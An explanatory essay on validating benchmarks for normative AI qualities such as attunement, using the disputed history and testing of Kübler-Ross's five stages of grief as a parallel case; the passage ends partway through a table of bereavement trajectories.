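# Validating measures of desirable AI behaviour when the underlying theory is disputed

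## What does it mean to validate a measure of good behaviour?

To validate a test is to find out whether its scores mean what its users think they mean. Psychologists and educational testers developed most of the methods for doing this, for qualities such as anxiety, self-esteem and mathematical ability that can't be observed directly. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have the same problem. They score language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on how many sums or coding tasks they get right, but also on harmlessness, coherence and attunement (roughly, how well a reply picks up on and responds to what the other person is feeling). People take a high score on any of these qualities as praise, but informed people disagree about what the words cover, and sometimes about whether a machine should have the quality at all.

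Psychologists have faced this situation before. For example, teachers taught the stages of grief for decades before anyone tested them. AI researchers usually measure behaviour with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's answers. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), benchmarks, unlike rulers and scales, indirectly measure abstract qualities that have no definite metric.

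### From prompts to a decision

In an invented example, a company wants to offer its chatbot to people who have recently lost a relative, and it builds a benchmark for attunement. Staff write 200 messages of the kind a bereaved user might send, and the chatbot answers each one once. A second large language model (LLM), known as an LLM judge, compares every answer with a written list of criteria and rates it from 0 to 100. The average rating is 82. The company announces that its chatbot is attuned to its users and opens the service.

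Attunement is the construct here, a property that people can only infer from what they observe. The judge's rating of a reply is an indicator, something observable that the company takes as a sign of attunement. The operationalisation is the whole procedure that turns attunement into 82, from the choice of messages to the averaging. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate the gap between a construct and its operationalisation with socioeconomic status. A researcher might use income as a measure of it, but an artist with a large fortune and a small income has a higher status than their income suggests.

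The company's number can go wrong at every step. The staff may have named the feeling outright in their messages ("I miss her so much"), while real users hint at it or ask about something else. The chatbot gave one reply to each message, and its tenth reply in a long conversation may be quite different. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 68% also relied on isolated, single-turn exchanges. The chatbot may also have met similar messages, with model answers, in its training data. The judge may favour long or warm replies regardless of content.

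An average can hide rare but serious failures. A chatbot that scores 90 on 180 messages and 10 on the other 20 also averages 82, and those 20 could be the messages from people who hint at suicide. The ratings have a standard deviation of 24, so the standard error of the average is 24/√200, or about 1.7. The 95% interval runs from roughly 79 to 85, so another chatbot that averages 80 is not clearly worse.

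The claim extends the result from 200 written messages to a general trait of the chatbot. The decision also assumes that an attuned chatbot is good for bereaved people and that a score of 82 is attuned enough. Yu and colleagues describe part of this chain of inferences as a proxy of a proxy, because evaluators first reduce an abstract idea to a set of scenarios and then reduce the scenarios to outputs and numbers. They point out that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve anybody's exposure to harm.

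### A repeatable score can measure the wrong thing

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when repeated. Without it, a score is of little use. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, which suggests that the model was unreliable.

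Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define reliability as the consistency of scores over replications of a measurement procedure, and add that no single definition of a replication is correct. The company therefore has to choose what to repeat. It could run the judge again on the same replies, collect new replies to the same messages, write 200 new messages, or use a different judge. A benchmark's scores might be consistent under the easiest of these checks but not under the others.

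Suppose a benchmark passes every reliability check, but its judge in effect rewards words about feelings. A user writes that her father died on Tuesday and asks how to register the death. One reply explains which office to ring and adds a kind sentence. Another spends a paragraph on how heavy this must be and never answers the question. The judge scores the second reply higher, today and next month, and so would any other judge with the same bias. The benchmark returns 82 every time, so it is perfectly reliable, but it measures emotional vocabulary. Lee and Harris note more generally that systematic bias can lower validity without affecting reliability.

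Real LLM judges can give steady verdicts while missing changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the format, register or word order, and should not have affected the verdict. Others made the claim bolder, for example by deleting a "may" or by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Three human annotators, and no model, decided which edits should change the verdict. On average, the judges kept their verdict for 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it for only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. When an edit removed a hedge, they changed their verdict about one time in five. The study tested judgements of overclaiming, on which the annotators agreed fairly well (85% of the time, pair by pair). It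 leaves open how judges would do on a concept as loose as attunement.

Even a published reliability figure may describe something other than the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a standard coefficient of internal consistency of 0.5223 for the verdicts of one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Error-free verdicts gave 0.5231, so the coefficient was largely determined by the set of answers being judged.

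So the company needs a different kind of evidence. Construct validity is how far evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the named construct. The 2014 edition of the American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* ties validity to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use, and says it is a mistake to speak of "the validity of the test". The score of 82 might be good enough for choosing between two drafts of the same chatbot but useless for deciding whether to open a bereavement service. Convergent evidence shows that different measures of the same construct agree, for example when the judge's ratings rise and fall with those of bereaved readers. Discriminant evidence shows that the measure does not merely track some other construct, such as politeness or length. Predictive evidence shows that the score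 predicts an outcome that matters outside the test, such as whether users later say they felt understood. All three kinds of evidence come in degrees, as does construct validity itself.

### When the name is already a verdict

Some constructs, such as "attunement" and "harmlessness", are normative, which means that their names imply that having the property is good or bad. "Words per reply" is not normative. If the invented benchmark were relabelled "frequency of emotional language", every rating would stay the same, but the score of 82 would no longer be praise. A critic could also call the same replies flattery, and then 82 would be a reason for concern.

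Yu and colleagues use two OpenAI models to distinguish descriptive from normative benchmarks. GPT-5 is plainly more capable than the much older GPT-2, but someone may still judge it less safe because it can help design weapons and GPT-2 cannot. That judgement requires a view about which harms count, and how much, as well as measurements.

### Four disputes

People who argue about a score of this kind may be arguing about four different things, and data can settle only two of them.

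Evaluators may disagree about what "attunement" means. One may take it to be naming the user's feeling, and another to be giving the user what the feeling calls for, which may be practical help such as a phone number. A survey can establish how people use the word, but not which sense an evaluator ought to measure. The evaluator can choose one and publish it. *The Benchmark Trap*, following a framework by Wallach and colleagues, calls the result a systematised concept, the specific definition that someone picks from a word's several meanings before building any measure. Jacobs and Wallach similarly ask the evaluator to state which meaning the measure is for, without requiring everyone to agree on it.

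Once the meaning is fixed, an evaluator still has to find out whether one property lies behind it. Recognising sadness, holding back advice and remembering what the user said earlier may or may not go together in chatbots. The evaluator can score many chatbots on each skill separately and check whether the scores rise and fall together, and whether training that improves one skill improves the others. If neither happens, the score of 82 is an average of unrelated skills.

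Data can also settle what the property causes, at least for a stated group and outcome. A company could randomly assign bereaved users to either a more attuned or a less attuned version of the chatbot, then ask them three months later how lonely they are and how often they see their friends.

Whether attunement is good is a separate question. Suppose the trial finds that users of the attuned version feel comforted in the evening but see their friends less by the spring. Two people could accept all of these results and still disagree about whether to release that version. The trial can correct the false beliefs about consequences that many people hold alongside their values, but someone still has to judge whether the comfort justifies the lost time with friends.

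In practice, the dispute about meaning and the dispute about value often overlap, and both can look like technical disagreements. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, and called it unfair. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that defendants with a high-risk score went on to reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and called it fair. These findings did not contradict each other, but several papers then proved that a system like COMPAS cannot satisfy both standards when the two groups reoffend at different rates. The parties had different ideas of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach argue that choosing between them means choosing which values to uphold, and that this choice was hidden in the mathematics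 from the people it affected most.

### How common the problem is

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how well makers of language model benchmarks deal with construct validity. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that did not present a new benchmark or that needed audio or video, which left 522. In a hand-checked sample of 50, the screen kept eight of the nine papers that belonged. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read the 522, kept 445, and answered the same questions about each: what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them, and what its makers concluded.

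| What the reviewers recorded | Share | Out of | Agreement beyond chance (0 = none, 1 = full) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | about 22% | all 445 | 0.07 |
| A contested definition | 47.8% | benchmarks with a definition | 0.32 |
| Some evidence or argument for construct validity | 53.4% | all 445 | 0.31 |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | all 445 | not reported |

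Reports of how many benchmarks have contested definitions differ because they use different denominators. In their results, Bean and colleagues report that 47.8% of the benchmarks with a definition had a contested one, but later in the same paper they apply that figure to all benchmarks. In a web summary also titled *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) write that roughly half of benchmarks lack clear, uncontested definitions. Using the denominators in the results, about 37% of all 445 benchmarks had a contested definition and another 22% had none, so nearly six in ten lacked an uncontested definition.

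The last column of the table gives a reason to treat the percentages as approximate. Two expert reviewers used the same questionnaire to independently code a random sample of 46 papers. They agreed on whether a paper explicitly defined what it measured only 54% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. The 22% figure is therefore rough, though the disagreement also suggests that many of the definitions were unclear.

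The figure for statistical tests means that in most of these papers a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is more than luck. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the figure does not mean that every reported difference between models is noise.

A minority of the benchmarks in the review measure normative constructs. Alignment, the effort to make models behave as people intend, accounts for 8.1% of the benchmarks. Bean and colleagues single it out as a category whose definitions are often contested, and give harmlessness as an example. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 38% explicitly grounded their definitions or indicators in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Both reviews depend on hand-coding, and Bean and colleagues' sample leaves out benchmarks that AI companies build and release without peer review.

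## How did the stages of grief become accepted before they were tested?

The best-known theory of grief holds that people go through five stages after a loss: denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance. Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, a psychiatrist working in Chicago, set them out in *On Death and Dying* (1969) after interviewing terminally ill patients. Counsellors, nurses and textbook writers later used the stages as an account of how bereaved people grieve. Researchers at Yale published a direct test of that account only in 2007.

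### Earlier accounts of mourning

The idea that grief follows a set course is older than Kübler-Ross. According to *The grief myth* (Lynam, 2026), Sigmund Freud argued in 1917 that mourners have to withdraw their emotional energy from the dead person little by little. This made grief a kind of work that a person could finish or fail to finish.

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby compared mourners with infants who have lost sight of the person who looks after them. Both cry, cling and get angry, and in infants this behaviour tends to bring the missing person back. Around 1970, Bowlby and his colleague Colin Murray Parkes described four phases of mourning: numbness, yearning and searching, disorganisation and despair, and reorganisation. Although this model at least described mourners, AIPC's *Theories of Grief and the Grieving Process*, an overview from an Australian college for counsellors,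 notes that there is little empirical evidence for it either.

### What the interviews could show

Kübler-Ross began her seminar with dying patients at the University of Chicago in 1965. The fullest account of her conclusions about them is the EKR Foundation's *5 Stages of Grief*. The foundation promotes her work and uses "5 Stages of Grief" as a trademark, so it has an interest in the matter, but it quotes her charts and papers in detail. The chart in her 1969 book has ten overlapping bands, including shock, preparatory grief and hope, and only five are numbered. But three months before the book appeared, a newspaper series under her name listed five stages in order. In a 1970 clinical paper, she described nine states and summed them up as five. She once told her son that she could give people thirteen stages, "but who would remember?"

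Interviews like Kübler-Ross's can show that some dying people feel angry, bargain for time or refuse to believe the diagnosis, and that many want to talk about it. This can help a nurse make sense of a patient's rage. But to show that denial comes before anger, researchers have to interview the same patients several times and classify each interview by a fixed rule. To show that most patients go through all five stages, they have to count how many in a representative sample do so. To show that the stages help, they have to compare patients who went through them with patients who didn't. Avis, Stroebe and Schut (2021), in *Stages of Grief Portrayed on the Internet*, credit Kübler-Ross with unprecedented insight into how terminally ill people adapt, but call it anecdotal.

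Researchers can still easily read a sequence into interviews. In *Anticipatory grief and experience of providing at-home palliative care among informal caregivers*, researchers in Croatia interviewed people who were looking after a dying husband or wife. Some were in denial, some were depressed and some were slowly accepting that their spouse would die. The researchers wrote that this could fit Kübler-Ross's stages, though they also reported the objections to the stages. But finding different people in different states doesn't show that any of them moved from one to the next.

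Some researchers tested the stages on dying patients early on. Charles Corr, an American scholar of death and bereavement, wrote in 1993 that studies from 1974 and 1979 gave the stages little support (quoted in a mailing-list post by Dennis, a psychology teacher). By then clinicians had long been applying the stages to people who were not dying.

### How the claim grew

Kübler-Ross herself helped extend her theory of dying to other losses, so critics are only partly right when they complain, as they often do, that other people misapplied it to grief. *On Death and Dying* already had a chapter on the patient's family, and in 1974 she extended the stages to blind patients and to paralysed Vietnam veterans. Her evidence was her impression of her own patients. She wrote that all those who went blind had gone through the same stages as the dying, and as "anyone else who is in the process of losing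 something very important".

It isn't obvious that stages describing dying people should also describe bereaved people. A widow can't bargain for another year as her dying husband could, and she has to accept decades of life without him rather than an event still to come. Someone would have had to study widows to find out whether their grief has much in common with the experience of dying.

The claim also widened from some people to everyone, as did other theories of grief. The psychologists Wortman and Silver (1989) reviewed the literature in *The Myths of Coping With Loss* and found writers assuming that virtually all people who suffer a major loss go through intense distress and then recover. A 1984 report by the American Institute of Medicine called such distress nearly universal after a bereavement. In principle, a single calm widow is an exception to a rule about everyone, but clinicians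 could explain such exceptions away. One of them wrote in 1969 that a newly disabled person who was not depressed must be in denial. On that reasoning, a calm patient confirms the theory as well as a weeping one does, so no observation can count against it.

Finally, writers turned descriptions of grief into advice. The Institute of Medicine report acknowledged that there was little evidence that an absence of grief was a bad sign, but still concluded that people who had not begun to grieve might need professional help. A 1980 manual for grief counsellors discouraged tranquillisers in the early stages, because mourners needed to feel their grief in full. Another author recommended "a pat on the back and kick in the pants" for people whose recovery had stalled. Kübler-Ross was not responsible for all of this advice, since as early as 1957 a writer on spinal injuries had advised doctors to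 force patients into a period of depression so that they could accept their loss.

Advice of this kind needs evidence that people who go through the stages end up better off than people who don't, and Kübler-Ross's interviews could not provide it. The names of the stages may have made the lack of evidence harder to notice. "Acceptance" sounds like an achievement and "denial" like a fault, so both words imply a value judgement, as "attunement" does, and readers can easily mistake a list of common reactions for a list of correct ones.

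### The challenge of 1989

The psychologists Wortman and Silver checked five common assumptions: that depression is inevitable after a loss, that its absence is a sign of trouble, that people have to "work through" the loss, that they recover fairly soon, and that they come to terms with what happened. Because much of the early research relied on loose interviews and biased samples, Wortman and Silver used what they considered the best available studies, most of which had standard measures and followed people over time.

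Depression was far from inevitable. In one study that applied strict diagnostic criteria, 35% of widows were definitely or probably depressed a month after their husband's death. Delayed grief, which clinicians had warned about, was rare. Of 32 widows with little distress at one month, 30 still had little two years later.

Recovery was not guaranteed either. The psychiatrist Erich Lindemann wrote in 1944 that, with the right help, an uncomplicated grief reaction usually settles in four to six weeks. But in a later study, 26% of widows were still highly distressed after two years. In another, two to four years after losing a husband or wife, 61% of those whose loss was sudden were still asking why it had happened, compared with 29% of those who had had some warning.

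Wortman and Silver's evidence on "working through" is weaker. They followed 124 parents who had lost a baby to sudden infant death syndrome, and those who did the most working through at three weeks were the most distressed at eighteen months. But their measure of working through included preoccupation with thoughts of the death. A parent who can't stop thinking about the death is probably already in distress, so the study may show little more than that early distress predicts later distress. Wortman and Silver made a similar point about depression. Some of the people worst affected may have had psychological problems long before the loss, and the studies couldn't separate those problems from the effects of the loss.

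This evidence counted against any theory in which everyone becomes depressed and reaches acceptance, though it didn't test whether anger comes before bargaining. Wortman and Silver described at least three common patterns. Some people go from high distress to low, some never show much distress, and some stay highly distressed for years. The traditional theories could explain only the first pattern.

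They also suggested why such beliefs survive contrary evidence. A clinician who expects delayed grief can dismiss a study that fails to find it by saying the researchers didn't look for long enough. And bereaved people who sense that their friends expect them to be over their loss may hide how they feel, so the friends see what the theory led them to expect.

### The defence

The strongest point in Kübler-Ross's favour is that she brought death and dying into the open, which she could have done with a quite different set of stages, or with none. Even Avis and colleagues, who want people to stop using the stages as a guide to grieving, acknowledge that she did this and that many people benefited. An article from IAHIP, an Irish association of psychotherapists, quotes a tribute that credits her with much of the growth of hospice and palliative care, in a health system that had stopped talking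 about death.

Her defenders also argue that critics have attacked a cruder theory than hers. *On Grief and Grieving* (2005), her posthumous book with David Kessler, says that the stages "are not stops on some linear timeline in grief" and that not everyone goes through all of them. The EKR Foundation adds that in 1978 she redrew the stages as interlocking circles with no order, and that by 1980 she was calling them "the old stuff". The foundation also accepts that people do not move through five stages in order, and that the ordered version was partly hers.

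This defence is fair to Kübler-Ross, but it leaves the theory with much less content. If the reactions can come in any order, overlap, return or never appear, hardly any observation could contradict the theory. It becomes a vocabulary for common feelings, which can be useful but doesn't let a widow predict what she will feel next. The 2005 book is also inconsistent about whether people can skip a stage. In a lecture handout, Stroebe quotes another line from it: "Anger is a necessary stage of the healing process".

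### The case for dropping the stages

The most sweeping criticism came from the bereavement researchers Stroebe, Schut and Boerner (2017) in *Cautioning Health-Care Professionals*. They argued that everyone, including bereaved people, should discard stage theory, and that at best it belongs in the history books. They objected that it has no sound evidence behind it, that its concepts are unclear, and that it explains nothing. It doesn't explain why depression should follow bargaining, for example. They also argued that it has no practical use, because it doesn't help clinicians identify people at risk, recognise grief that has gone wrong, or decide who should get treatment. That last objection would still apply even if most people did go through the stages in order.

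The harm disturbed them most. People who expect to go through the stages, and don't, may conclude that they are grieving wrongly, and their friends and doctors may think so too. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Avis and colleagues cite two grief counsellors who report "horror stories" from thousands of clients. The counsellors' organisation bases its case on these stories in the Grief Recovery Method's *Stages of Grief*, and it offers a rival programme. Its clients are also people who sought help, so their stories can't show how often the stages upset mourners in general. Avis and colleagues also cite research in which people who break social norms meet with anger or blame, but they only infer that mourners who skip a stage would be treated the same way.

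Lynam interviewed 13 adults in Ireland who had lost a parent or sibling while at school. One woman, whose father had died ten years earlier, said, "I thought I was doing it wrong. Like I'd skipped a stage or something." The thought clearly distressed her, but she also said that everyone else seemed to be moving on, so she might have felt much the same if she had never heard of the five stages.

There is good reason to think that the stages have hurt some people, but little evidence of how many, how badly, or whether the stages comforted others. The critics' evidence of harm is largely what people told counsellors and interviewers, the same kind of evidence that Kübler-Ross had for the stages. Avis and colleagues themselves ask for further verification of the harm. Researchers could test for it by randomly giving bereaved people leaflets that either describe or omit the stages, then following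 them for a year.

Ann Jurecic, a professor of English at Rutgers University, also complained that the 2017 paper had quoted her out of context. The journal printed the exchange under the paper's title (Jurecic, Stroebe and colleagues, 2017). The quotation came from her short 2015 essay in *The Lancet* about memoirs of mourning. She said the paper presented her as claiming that there is a "right way to mourn", an idea she had explicitly rejected. Stroebe and colleagues replied that she did criticise the stage model but had presented it as the state of knowledge, and had ignored decades of research on how varied grief is.

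In their reply, the three researchers conceded that Jurecic was no advocate of the stages, so her essay is poor evidence that people still believe in them. The dispute doesn't affect the objections to the theory, but it does bear on how widespread stage thinking is. The researchers were not quite consistent about this. They opened their paper by describing science and practice as "deeply stuck" in stage theory, but wrote in their reply that it is no longer the one model everyone turns to, even among doctors.

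### How far the belief persists

Corr reviewed how the stages are presented in American textbooks, textbooks from ten other countries and social work texts. Avis and colleagues report that he found the five stages in most of them. Many textbook authors warned that not everyone goes through every stage or follows the same order, but many also ignored legitimate criticisms, or conflated dying with bereavement and attributed the combined account to *On Death and Dying*.

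Avis and colleagues then searched Google for phrases such as "help with grief" in English and Dutch. They took sites from the first two pages of results in 2017 and, in 2020, analysed the 72 that were eligible and still online. Of these, 44 (61%) described the five stages. The share was lower among Dutch sites (8 of 23) than among South African ones (14 of 18). The table summarises some of the content of the 44 sites.

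| Statement on the website | Sites, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| The stages do not come in a fixed order | 26 |
| The stages exist (stated as fact) | 22 |
| Not everyone goes through all five | 22 |
| The stages misrepresent grief | 10 |
| Research on the stages is lacking | 4 |
| The stages came from terminally ill patients | 4 |
| The stages can be harmful | 4 |

The sites averaged 1.9 for criticism and 3.6 for endorsement on a scale from 0 to 12. The researchers devised this scale themselves and didn't count warnings about the order of the stages as criticism, because a site that says "you may skip a stage" still treats the stages as real. If they had counted those warnings, the sites would have scored considerably higher for criticism. The counts in the table don't depend on that choice, and they show that readers were far more likely to learn that the stages are flexible than that the evidence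 for them is poor.

Surveys suggest that many people believe even the rigid version. Avis and colleagues cite one that asked Americans how true it is that grief can be expected to go through "a predictable series of stages, starting with denial and ending with acceptance". Among the general public, 30% called this definitely true and 38% probably true. Among mental health professionals, the figures were 8% and 38%, a total of 46%, though the same article later gives the total as 44%. Sawyer (2024), who co-wrote the survey, puts the professionals' total at close to half in *Examining Myths About Grief and Bereavement*. The survey had only 210 participants, so the two-point difference matters little.

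The belief appears even more common in Italy. *Misconceptions on Grief and Bereaved People's Needs* (2026) reports that 94.8% of 233 people agreed with a nearly identical statement. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and then through those people's contacts, so the figure may not hold for Italians in general. Of the participants, 87 were health and social care workers, and the study found no evidence that they did better on this question than the teachers or the public.

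Professionals who believe in the stages might not use them with clients. In *Revising ruling discourses*, McCoyd, Goldblatt Hyatt and colleagues (2023) asked 964 mental health clinicians to answer knowledge questions and respond to a case. They judged 34.2% of the clinicians knowledgeable and 47.9% questionable. They found that the remaining 17.9% still used Kübler-Ross's stages for grief, more than fifty years after she described them in dying people.

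## What did the tests of the stages of grief find?

The main test of the stages on bereaved people used the Yale Bereavement Study, a set of interviews in Connecticut between 2000 and 2003. In *An empirical examination of the stage theory of grief*, Maciejewski, Zhang and colleagues (2007) tested whether disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance follow the course that the theory predicts. The results were mixed, and both supporters and sceptics of the theory could cite them. Other researchers tracked bereaved people individually and found that few showed even the temporary rise in distress that most theories of grief assume.

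### The Yale study

The team approached 575 people, many from a list of the newly widowed, and 317 agreed to take part. In *Prolonged Grief Disorder* (2009), Prigerson, Horowitz and colleagues report that 27 of those who declined said they were too upset and 23 said they were doing fine.

The team tested the stages on 233 of the 317 people. It left out those with complicated grief, meaning grief so intense and lasting that the researchers regarded it as a disorder. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, lists traumatic deaths and missing data among the other reasons for leaving people out. According to Pallimed's *Good Grief* (2007), a post on a palliative care blog, 84% of the 233 had lost a husband or wife, 97% were white, 71% were women and just over half were over 65.

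A sample that leaves out people with complicated grief will show grief fading sooner than it does among bereaved people in general, because those people grieve intensely for a long time and would have kept the average distress high in the second year.

Interviewers asked one question about each reaction and rated how often the person felt it, from 1 (less than once a month) to 5 (several times a day). They saw each person up to three times in two years. The five reactions differed slightly from Kübler-Ross's five stages. The researchers took yearning from Bowlby and Parkes and did not ask about bargaining, so they could not test whether bargaining is a stage.

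Psychiatric News reported these average scores:

| Reaction | 1 to 6 months after the death | 12 to 24 months after the death |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 4.11 | 4.70 |
| Yearning | 3.77 | 2.64 |
| Depression | 2.29 | 1.80 |
| Disbelief | 2.27 | 1.61 |
| Anger | 1.87 | 1.55 |

Acceptance had the highest score from the start, and yearning was the most frequent negative reaction throughout, whereas the theory predicts that disbelief will dominate at first and acceptance will come last. More than half of the participants must have felt acceptance at least daily (a score of 4 or 5) during the first six months, because the average acceptance score in that period was 4.11. Even if everyone who scored 4 or 5 had scored 5, and everyone else had scored 3, 56% of the sample would have to be in the higher group to produce that average.

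Holly Prigerson, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that most participants were older widows who had been able to prepare for the death. Those who had known for at least six months that the illness was terminal reported acceptance more often. After the paper appeared, she received many emails from bereaved relatives, including parents of murdered children, who were dismayed by the result. She replied that such parents probably grieve differently, and that the study was about natural deaths late in life.

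A defender of the stages could also object that the question about acceptance measured the wrong thing. A widow may fully accept that her husband is dead without being at peace with it. Members of the team drew this distinction between cognitive and emotional acceptance in a 2008 editorial, and wrote that Kübler-Ross meant the emotional kind. They had already developed a 12-item questionnaire to measure emotional acceptance in cancer patients. The Yale study measured acceptance with a single question, so the strongest evidence against the stages depends on how participants understood that question.

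### What rescaling does

The evidence for the stages came from a further step. The researchers modelled how each reaction rose and fell over the two years, then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The usual way to do this is to subtract a curve's lowest value from each score and divide by the distance between its lowest and highest values:

rescaled score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

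In the table, for example, average anger runs from 1.55 to 1.87, so a score of 1.71 becomes 0.5 after rescaling. Average yearning runs from 2.64 to 3.77, so a score of about 3.2 becomes 0.5. Both rescaled curves peak at 1, although the highest average for anger is well below the lowest for yearning.

Rescaling doesn't change when a reaction peaks, so it is a reasonable way to compare the timing of peaks. In the rescaled curves, disbelief was highest at one month, yearning at four, anger at five and depression at six, while acceptance rose throughout. This is the order the theory predicts. But rescaling makes small and large rises look the same size, and it removes the information about which reaction people feel most. In a stage theory, each reaction should be the strongest for a time, and the rescaled curves can't show whether any of them was.

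Prigerson called the odds of getting this exact sequence by chance minuscule. Five reactions can peak in 120 different orders, so if all were equally likely, the chance would be less than 1%. But disbelief was highest at the start of the observation period and acceptance at the end. People could predict both without believing in stages, if they think that shock fades and that people gradually come to terms with a death. The other three reactions can peak in six orders, so the chance of getting the predicted one is one in six. NEJM Clinician describes the version of the theory under test as having four elements, one of which combines yearning and anger. On that version, either could come first, so the chance rises to one in three.

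The peaks also lie close together, and the team did not interview anyone every month. The first interview took place 6.3 months after the death on average, later than the peak of every negative reaction. The one-month gaps between the peaks of yearning, anger and depression therefore depend on curves fitted to scores from many people, interviewed at different times after their loss.

### One set of results, several readings

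In the same abstract, the researchers wrote under "Results" that the low level of disbelief at the start was "counter to stage theory", but under "Conclusions" they referred to the "identification of the normal stages of grief". Prigerson told Psychiatric News that the results "both confirm and disconfirm" the theory.

The public mostly heard that the study had confirmed the stage theory. Dana-Farber, the Boston cancer institute where Prigerson worked, stated in its press release, *Study confirms normal patterns of grief, highlights yearning*, that the data had confirmed the theory, though the release included Prigerson's caution that not everyone goes through the exact sequence. Harvard's *Adjusting to death of a loved one* (2007) repeated the sentence about confirmation. The Washington Diplomat's *After the Loss* (2008) reported that a study had found Kübler-Ross's stages "for the most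 part on target", and listed bargaining among them.

The psychologists George Bonanno and Kathrin Boerner wrote to the journal to point out that even in the earliest months, people felt acceptance more often than any other reaction. Silver and Wortman, who had challenged older beliefs about grief in 1989, also sent a critical letter. In reply, the researchers defended their single questions as among the most informative for evaluating prolonged grief disorder, their later name for complicated grief. This is an odd defence, because they had removed people with that disorder from the sample, and a question that detects severe grief well may be poor at tracking small changes in ordinary grief. In their 2008 editorial, the researchers listed both letters among commentaries "still attempting to discredit" the theory.

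But in the same editorial, the researchers largely gave up the idea of stages. They proposed "states, not stages", because yearning had prevailed throughout and the other reactions overlapped. They also suggested that grief and acceptance may be two aspects of the same thing, since one falls as the other rises. They still said that the reactions peaked in exactly the predicted order, but called for more frequent interviews to find out whether grief moves through stages at all.

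The average scores are good evidence against the claim that each reaction dominates in turn. The order in which the reactions peaked is weak evidence for a much narrower claim about when the average level of each reaction is highest.

### Why averages can show a sequence that nobody follows

Even a clear sequence of averages would not show that anyone goes through the stages. Suppose three people rate their reactions from 0 to 3 in each of the first three months after a loss. Ann feels only disbelief, Ben only yearning and Carl only anger.

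| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's disbelief | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's yearning | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Carl's anger | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Average disbelief | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Average yearning | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Average anger | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

Each average is one person's score divided by three, because the other two people score 0. The averages peak in the order disbelief, yearning, anger, as a stage theory predicts. But none of the three people moves from one reaction to another. Ann never yearns, Ben is never angry, and Carl never doubts that the death happened.

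Averages can also hide a real sequence. If everyone went through the same stages but some took a week and others a year, the average curves would overlap and might be nearly flat. So the overlap in the Yale data doesn't refute the stages either. To settle the question, researchers would have to look at each person's scores over time and count how many people follow the predicted order.

### Five reactions or one?

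The editorial also raised a problem of discriminant evidence. The four negative indicators, disbelief, yearning, anger and sadness, correlated so highly with one another that, as the researchers acknowledged, they may be aspects of a single construct, grief. The researchers found the high correlations understandable because three of the four indicators came from the same questionnaire, whose questions were known to correlate. Prigerson and colleagues later examined 22 possible symptoms in the Yale interviews and concluded that these also lay along one dimension, from mild grief to severe.

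This makes the order of the peaks harder to interpret. If all four questions measure how badly someone is grieving, small differences in when the answers peak may reflect the wording of the questions more than four separate emotions. An evaluator who uses one LLM judge to rate a chatbot's warmth, listening and tact has the same problem if the three ratings always rise and fall together.

High correlations don't rule out stages, though, because correlations between people can't show what happens within one person. Someone who grieves intensely may score higher than other people on everything and still feel disbelief before anger.

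### A second sample

Holland and Neimeyer (2010), in *An examination of stage theory of grief*, looked for the same five reactions in a very different group, an ethnically diverse sample of young adults, 441 of whom had lost someone to natural causes and 173 to violence. If grief goes through stages, the time since the death should predict a good deal about how a person feels. They found limited support for this. They also saw some signs that distress rose and acceptance fell as the second anniversary of the death approached, which is hard to fit into a sequence that ends in acceptance.

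How far people had made sense of the death predicted their reactions much better than how much time had passed. This could mean that finding meaning eases grief, but it is presumably also easier to make sense of a death once the distress has faded. FORRT's database entry *An Empirical Examination of the Stage Theory of Grief* lists this study as the only replication of the Yale test and records the outcome as mixed.

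### Following people one by one

Bonanno, Wortman and colleagues (2002), in *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief*, had already followed individuals, and they had interviews from before the death, which almost all studies of grief lack. In 1987 and 1988, a survey team had interviewed 1,532 married people in the Detroit area, in couples where the husband was at least 65. The team then checked newspaper obituaries and state death records for deaths of spouses. Over the following years, 319 participants lost their husband or wife. Bonanno and colleagues studied the 205 who gave interviews both 6 and 18 months after the death, 180 of whom were women.

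They measured depression with nine questions, and counted people as depressed before the loss if they scored above the 80th percentile of the whole survey. They then compared each person's later scores with their starting score. A change counted only if it exceeded one standard deviation within the person's group (initially depressed or not). For people who had not been depressed, a rise also had to take them above the survey average to count as a grief reaction. Five patterns covered 90% of the sample. The last three columns give average depression in standard deviations, with 0 as the survey average.

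| Pattern | People (share of 205) | Before the death | 6 months after | 18 months after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilient: low throughout | 94 (45.9%) | −0.34 | −0.44 | −0.54 |
| Chronic grief: rises and stays high | 32 (15.6%) | −0.53 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| Common grief: rises, then falls | 22 (10.7%) | −0.45 | 0.76 | −0.41 |
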